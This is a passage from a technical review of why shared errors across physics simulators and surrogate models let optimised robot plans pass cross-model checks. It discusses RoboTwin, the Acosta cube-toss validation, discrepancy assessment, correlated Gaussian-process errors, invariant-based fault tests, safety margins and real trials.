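Shared code has the same effect. Zhou and colleagues traced the false contacts in the RoboTwin benchmark to a fixed threshold in version 5.3.1 of PhysX. That version treats triangles smaller than about 1.7 cm² as having no area when it calculates distances, which causes mistakes at thin walls. With the far smaller threshold of version 5.4.0, faulty episodes fell from 18 to 1 in the can task and from 6 to 0 in a bowl task. Other simulators built on version 5.3.1 may well have the same fault, and comparing two of them would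 not reveal it.

It isn't always obvious that two programs share code. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Newton, a physics program that uses MuJoCo to simulate rigid bodies. An engineer who checked a walking robot's gait in both Newton and MuJoCo would largely be running the same code twice.

Models can also share errors because they were built from the same data. Singh's learned simulators were poor at detecting falls because their training data contained none, and a second network trained on the same recording would probably be no better. One of the five scores in *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discoVery and Exploration)* came from a Gaussian process fitted to the results of a detailed simulation, whose material parameters had been fitted to laboratory tests. Any error in those parameters would affect both the simulation and the Gaussian process.

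The last step in that chain is common, since engineers often make the cheap model from the expensive one. The *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) lists adapting the cheap model with results from the expensive one as one of three main strategies for combining them. Suppose the cheap model copies the expensive one with an error a(x). Then

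L(x) = H(x) + a(x), so e_L = e_H + a, and the gap is a.

The gap contains only the copying error. If the copy gives plan C a score of 10.7 and the expensive model gives it 10.5, the gap is 0.2, although both scores are more than 7 points too high. Training the copy on more runs of the expensive model brings the gap closer to zero but does not change e_H, the expensive model's own error. The check can still catch plans that exploit the copying error, but not plans that exploit only e_H.

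### Simulators compared with real impacts

Researchers need real data to measure an error that two or more models share. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) used 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulation from the cube's real position and speed, and tuned each simulator's friction, stiffness and damping to match the recordings as closely as possible.

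| Simulator | Treatment of contact | Average position error (% of cube width) | Average rotation error | Tuned friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | Springs and dampers | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | Softened rigid contact | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | Rigid contact | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.36 |

Drake and Bullet treat contact very differently, but the cube bounced too little in both. On most tosses this made little difference, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one had bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. All three simulators also predicted several tosses badly. Acosta and colleagues found nothing that clearly set these tosses apart, though many involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction. Shorter time steps did not improve any simulator's predictions.

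A tilt test gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, which none of the tuned values matched. The tuned friction values probably compensated for other faults, as the tuned efficiency did in the simple-machine example.

The team also recorded 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, and simulated the 50 milliseconds around each landing in Drake and MuJoCo. Both reproduced the vertical motion well. But when the robot landed on its heels, both simulated robots twisted more sharply than the real one, whatever the contact settings. Acosta and colleagues suggest that this is because both simulators represent contact as points, which cannot resist twisting, while a real foot touches the ground over an area. In a search for ways to turn the robot quickly, both simulators might make turning on the heels look more effective than it is.

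The paper doesn't report the gap between simulators on each toss or jump, so we cannot tell how many bad predictions checking that gap would have caught. Two simulators with the same average error can also be wrong in different ways. The missing bounce and the excess twist are better evidence of shared error because they show the direction of the error as well as its size.

Wang and colleagues recorded a real Newton's cradle, the toy in which one steel ball strikes a row of others and the last one swings out. The last ball left with 93% of the first ball's momentum, compared with about 19% in the simulator Isaac Sim, which uses PhysX, and about 24% in the simulator Newton. The two simulators therefore differed by about 6 percentage points, while their errors were about 74 and 69 points.

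A shared parameter may explain this. Both programs took their physical settings from the same set of measurements, and elsewhere in the study the team describes the balls as having a coefficient of restitution of 0.20. This would mean that two colliding balls separate at only a fifth of the speed at which they met. With so little bounce, the five balls would swing off almost together, each with about a fifth of the momentum. That is close to what both programs predicted, and it is incompatible with the real 93%. If this figure went into both programs, using two different solvers could not have exposed the mistake. (The team also left most other settings at their defaults, which may have contributed.)

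### What remains after a check

A gap check can reject most of the plans that exploit only the cheap model and still pass mostly bad plans. Suppose that, of the 100 plans the cheap model ranks highest, 90 exploit only the cheap model, 8 exploit both models and 2 are sound. Assume for simplicity that the check passes the last ten. Even if it rejects all of the other 90, 8 of the 10 plans it passes are bad.

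| Share of the 90 that the check catches | Plans left | Exploit the cheap model alone | Exploit both models | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 55 | 82% | 15% | 4% |
| 95% | 14.5 | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| All | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

A check that catches 95% is worth having because it raises the share of sound plans from 2% to 14%. If the engineer built the plans in random order, finding a sound one would take about 34 attempts on average without the check and about 5 with it.

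Even so, a plan that passes the check is more likely than not to exploit an error that both models share. Catching more of the other 90 plans would not change that, because there would still be four shared exploits for every sound plan, as there were before the check. Adding a third model with the same omission would not help either.

The engineer will probably pick the surviving plan with the highest score. Shared errors inflate scores in both models, so that plan may be even more likely to be an exploit than a survivor picked at random. For example, plan C scores higher than plan A in both models.

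The problem can also get worse if the check is part of the search. A search that favours agreement between the models, as MultiSim's does, can add new shared exploits, whereas the number stays at eight when the engineer applies the check once.

### Internal and external discrepancy

An engineer who suspects a shared error needs some idea of its size. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) divides the difference between a simulator and reality into two parts. *Internal discrepancy* is the part that can be assessed by experimenting on the simulator. *External discrepancy* is the rest, including the effects of known and unknown omissions and anything that could have been assessed by experiments nobody had time to run.

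To assess the internal part, the engineer picks a plan and runs it many times with small changes to the simulator. The changes might be different starting conditions, a constant that drifts over time, random noise at each step or a more careful way of solving the equations. If f(x) is the usual score for plan x and f(x, d₁), …, f(x, d_k) are its scores with k different changes, then

bias(x) = f(x) − average of the k scores,

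and the variance of the k scores shows how sensitive the plan is to the changes. The engineer repeats this for other plans and fits a statistical model to the results, which gives an estimate for plans not yet tested.

Comparing a coarse mesh with a fine one is an experiment of this kind, so it measures internal discrepancy. The missing battery in plan C is an external discrepancy as long as the roboticist cannot add a battery to the simulator.

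Goldstein and colleagues illustrated the method with a simple simulator of predators and prey. Their stand-in for reality was a more complicated program with random events, slightly different starting populations, and birth and death rates that drifted over time. They ran the simple simulator with 750 settings and kept the 60 that matched the data, allowing for a discrepancy of 15%. They then ran each of these settings 200 times, varying the starting populations and letting the rates drift.

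The internal discrepancy was largest near the population peaks and differed considerably between settings, so a single figure for all settings would have been misleading. The altered runs also showed how errors at different times were related. The team used this relationship to correct the forecast of the second population peak from the simulator's error on the first, which made the forecast more accurate. The same approach could help with plans if one cause produces errors in several gaits, because a real trial of one gait would then help correct the scores of the others.

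For the external part, the team added 2% of the simulator's output, a figure they chose rather than measured. The example is a weak test of this choice, because the altered runs already varied two of the things the team knew were different in their "reality". For plan C, 2% of the expensive model's score is about 0.2 points, and the actual error is 7.5.

### An imagined better simulator

Goldstein and colleagues also describe a more careful way to choose an allowance, which Goldstein and Rougier proposed in 2009. The engineer imagines a much better simulator, with every refinement to the science and numerical methods they can think of. This is the *reified model*, written f*. Nobody can run it, but the engineer can say how its results would probably differ from the real simulator's. The engineer then treats any remaining difference between f* and reality as random error with no further pattern.

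Suppose the roboticist summarizes the expensive model with the line

H(x) = 3 + 3x,

where x is how hard a gait drives the motors. Plan A is at x = 1.5 and scores 7.5. Plan C is at x = 2.5 and scores 10.5. For the reified model, the roboticist writes

f*(x) = a* + b*x,

with best guesses of 3 for both a* and b*. Because a better simulator might show hard-driven gaits gaining less, the roboticist is unsure about the slope as well as the starting level. If the standard deviation of a* is 0.5 and that of b* is s, and the two are independent, the standard deviation of f*(x) is √(0.5² + s²x²).

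With s = 1, this is 1.6 for plan A and 2.5 for plan C. A cautious rule that subtracts two standard deviations gives estimates of 4.3 for A and 5.4 for C, so the roboticist still picks C. With s = 2, the estimates are 1.4 for A and 0.5 for C, so the roboticist picks A. A fixed allowance for every plan would lower both scores equally, so it could not have changed the choice.

The two models' scores do not help the roboticist choose between s = 1 and s = 2. The reified model makes the assumption explicit and lets the allowance grow for plans that someone has reason to distrust, but its value depends on that person's judgement.

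Engineers who know what is missing from both models can allow for it specifically. Goldstein and colleagues cite earlier work on a model of Atlantic Ocean circulation, in which researchers added an imaginary extra compartment and assessed how it would change the results. A roboticist could similarly add a rough battery model to the simulator and try several values for the voltage drop. That might be enough to expose plan C without a real trial. Only the general allowance can account for an omission that nobody has thought of.

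### Statistical models that let errors correlate

A different approach is to tell the search algorithm that some models are likely to be wrong together. In the extended version of their method, Poloczek and colleagues put the models into groups and assume that

score from a model = true score + group error + that model's own error.

Each error is a separate Gaussian process. One group might contain several meshes for the same equations of wing flutter, and another several meshes for a different set of equations. Poloczek and colleagues add that physical experiments can also share errors when they are run in the same laboratory or by people with the same training.

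This prevents the algorithm from treating agreement within a group as independent confirmation. Suppose the group error has a standard deviation of 2 and each model's own error has a standard deviation of 1. The error in the average score of two models in the group then has a standard deviation of √(4 + 1/2), or 2.1. With ten models it is still 2.0. If the algorithm treated all the errors as independent, it would calculate 1.6 for two models and 0.7 for ten.

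Grouping the models does not reveal the group error. If all the models are in one group, a true score of 3 with a group error of 7.5 produces the same results as a true score of 10.5 with no group error. Poloczek and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the algorithm can also observe the true score without bias. That assumption is reasonable when the algorithm can use real trials, but not when the expensive model's score is treated as the true score.

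Thomison and Allaire instead estimate the correlation from the models themselves, with a method that they also call reification. It treats each model in turn as the improved one. If that model's error has a standard deviation of σ and the other model's score differs by Δ, the estimated correlation between their errors is

σ / √(σ² + Δ²).

The method then averages the two estimates. Suppose σ is 2 for both models. On plan C, where the scores differ by 0.5, the method computes a correlation of 0.97. Averaging then reduces the standard deviation only from 2 to 1.98, so the agreement rightly adds almost no confidence. On plan B, where the scores differ by 7, the correlation is 0.27 and the standard deviation falls to 1.6. This is odd, because a 7-point disagreement should make most people less confident.

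Estimating correlations this way requires no observational data, which a University of Maryland news story presents as an advantage. But the formula still needs σ, which cannot be determined from the gap. Here a σ of 2 is much too small for plan C, and the combined score of about 10.8 is almost four standard deviations above the true score.

When the correlation is unknown, engineers who combine sensor readings often use a more cautious rule called *covariance intersection*. *On the Consistency and Confidence of Distributed Dynamic State Estimation* (2015) explains that the result is never overconfident, whatever the correlation, as long as the original uncertainties were not underestimated. The rule is too cautious when the errors are only weakly related. For a single score, it uses the model with the smaller standard deviation and ignores the other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*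 (2026) describes a less cautious version that splits each error into an independent part and a part with unknown correlation. Agreement between the models can then still add some confidence, but someone has to decide how large each part is.

### Models built on different assumptions

If two models omit the same effect, the obvious remedy is to add a third that includes it. This requires no real data, but it is hard to know in advance which models will fail differently.

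Wang and colleagues stretched, sheared, twisted and bent soft and hard foam blocks, then simulated all eight cases in three programs. Genesis and Newton both represent foam with the *material point method*, which follows a cloud of particles, while Isaac Sim divides the foam into small connected elements. The errors of Isaac Sim and Newton were within 8% of each other in every case, even though the two programs use different methods. Genesis, which uses the same method as Newton, had a smaller error in seven of the eight.

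The measure shows only how far each simulation was from the real foam, so Isaac Sim and Newton might have been wrong in different directions. Still, an engineer who paired them because their methods differ might have had little protection against errors they share.

Using more models doesn't guarantee a better answer either. The same team used six video-generating models to continue a picture of a swinging pendulum, in ten combinations of model and prompt. The real pendulum took 1.06 seconds to swing back and forth, while the generated ones took between 1.83 and 17.95 seconds. In the videos of a falling ball, every estimate of the acceleration was also far too low, at most 1.84 m/s² against a real 9.81, so a majority vote would have been wrong in both cases.

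If a third model is built on other assumptions, its predictions will also differ from those of the first two for some good plans. The engineer then has to decide which model to trust, and may need a real trial to find out.

### Checking the laws of physics

Some errors violate a known physical law, and an engineer can test for them without a second model. A frictionless pendulum with no motor should keep the same total energy. In Wang and colleagues' pendulum test, Genesis gained about 4% over a long simulation, while Isaac Sim and Newton lost 3% and 2%. An energy check might also have exposed the evolved soft robots that drew free energy from the floor, even if a second simulator had the same fault.

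Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) turned this idea into a systematic test in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*. They listed equations that a correct simulator should satisfy, such as one that keeps each link of a robot arm at a fixed length. They then measured how badly a simulator's recorded motion violated each equation, compared with a reference system. Because each equation has a physical meaning, the test shows which constraint has failed.

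Without measurement noise, the test found all 15 faults planted in simulators of a two-link pendulum and a robot arm, and identified the violated constraint each time. The faults included wrong masses, missing terms and swapped sensor readings. With a small amount of noise, the test found 11 or 12 of them, depending on how the data were grouped.

A comparison of 350 pairs of software releases across 11 standard simulated environments showed no sign that the physics had changed, so it gave no warning of any fault. A test against the equations did reveal one in the robot arm. The program recorded the joint angles at the end of each time step but took the fingertip's position from an earlier point in the calculation. All six software versions checked had this inconsistency. At about six billionths, it was too small to affect training, but it shows that a test against equations can find an error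 that every version shares.

The method needs a trusted reference, and passing the test does not prove that a simulator is right. It does not yet work for walking robots with complicated contact, where many exploits occur. Numerical error can also hide a fault. At the pendulum's normal time step of 0.2 seconds, energy drifted so much that the test could not identify the cause of even a 30% error in a mass or length. With a step of 0.05 seconds, it could identify the cause of a 0.1% error.

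Plan C would probably pass. A simulator that leaves out the battery's voltage drop can still satisfy every law of mechanics, because it consistently models a different robot, one with an unlimited battery.

### Safety margins

Engineers have long allowed for unknown errors by adding a safety margin to their requirements. If a gait must have a true score of at least 6 and the roboticist adds a margin of 3, its score from the expensive model must be at least 9. This rule rejects plan A, which scores 7.5 and has a true score of 7, but accepts plan C, which scores 10.5 and has a true score of only 3.

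No other fixed margin solves this problem. A margin above 4.5 rejects both plans, and any smaller margin that rejects C also rejects A. A fixed margin works when shared errors are similar in size across plans. When the search has found a plan with an unusually large error, that plan needs a larger margin, as in the reified example with s = 2.

Setting a margin requires no real data if the engineer relies on judgement, but only real data can show whether it is large enough.

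### Real trials where the models agree

A roboticist who runs real trials only on plans where the models disagree will never test plan C, so some trials have to go to plans that score well under both models.

In the earlier example with 14.5 surviving plans, testing two at random would have about a 99% chance of exposing at least one bad plan. Rarer exploits take more trials to find. If the roboticist tests 29 randomly chosen plans on which the models agree and finds no exploits, they can be 95% confident that exploits make up less than 10% of such plans, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

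This bound, like any from a random sample, applies only to the kind of plan that the roboticist sampled. The roboticist should therefore sample from the plans that the search returns, and draw a new sample if the search continues.

After a failed trial of plan C, a discrepancy model like Kennedy and O'Hagan's (2001) would also lower the predicted scores of similar gaits. It would lower the score of a very different gait that drains the battery only if the roboticist described gaits by a relevant feature, such as their torque.

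Some real measurements don't require running a complete plan. Acosta and colleagues learned about contact by throwing a cube, and a roboticist could measure a battery's voltage under load on a workbench. Such tests are usually cheaper and safer than running an unfamiliar gait, and they identify the cause of an error directly. But someone has to suspect the battery before measuring it, whereas a trial of plan C would reveal the low score even if nobody suspected the battery.
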